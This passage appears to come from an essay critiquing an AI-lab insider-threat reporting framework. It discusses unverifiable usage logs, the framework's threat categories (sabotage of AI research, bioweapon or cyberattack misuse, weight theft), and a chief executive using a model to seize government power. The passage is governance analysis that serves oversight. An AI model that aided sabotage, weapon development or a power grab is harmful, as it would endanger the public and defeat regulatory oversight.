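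A regulator reading a report in this format would learn that a log exists and roughly how it works, but would have no independent count of the uses that should be in it. The report is also aimed at other dangers. Delaney and colleagues define insider threats as employees or contractors who abuse their access. They group the possible harms into sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and theft of a model's weights. A chief executive who privately asks a model how to gain control of a government does not fit easily into any of these categories, and he would probably approve the report before it went to the regulator.
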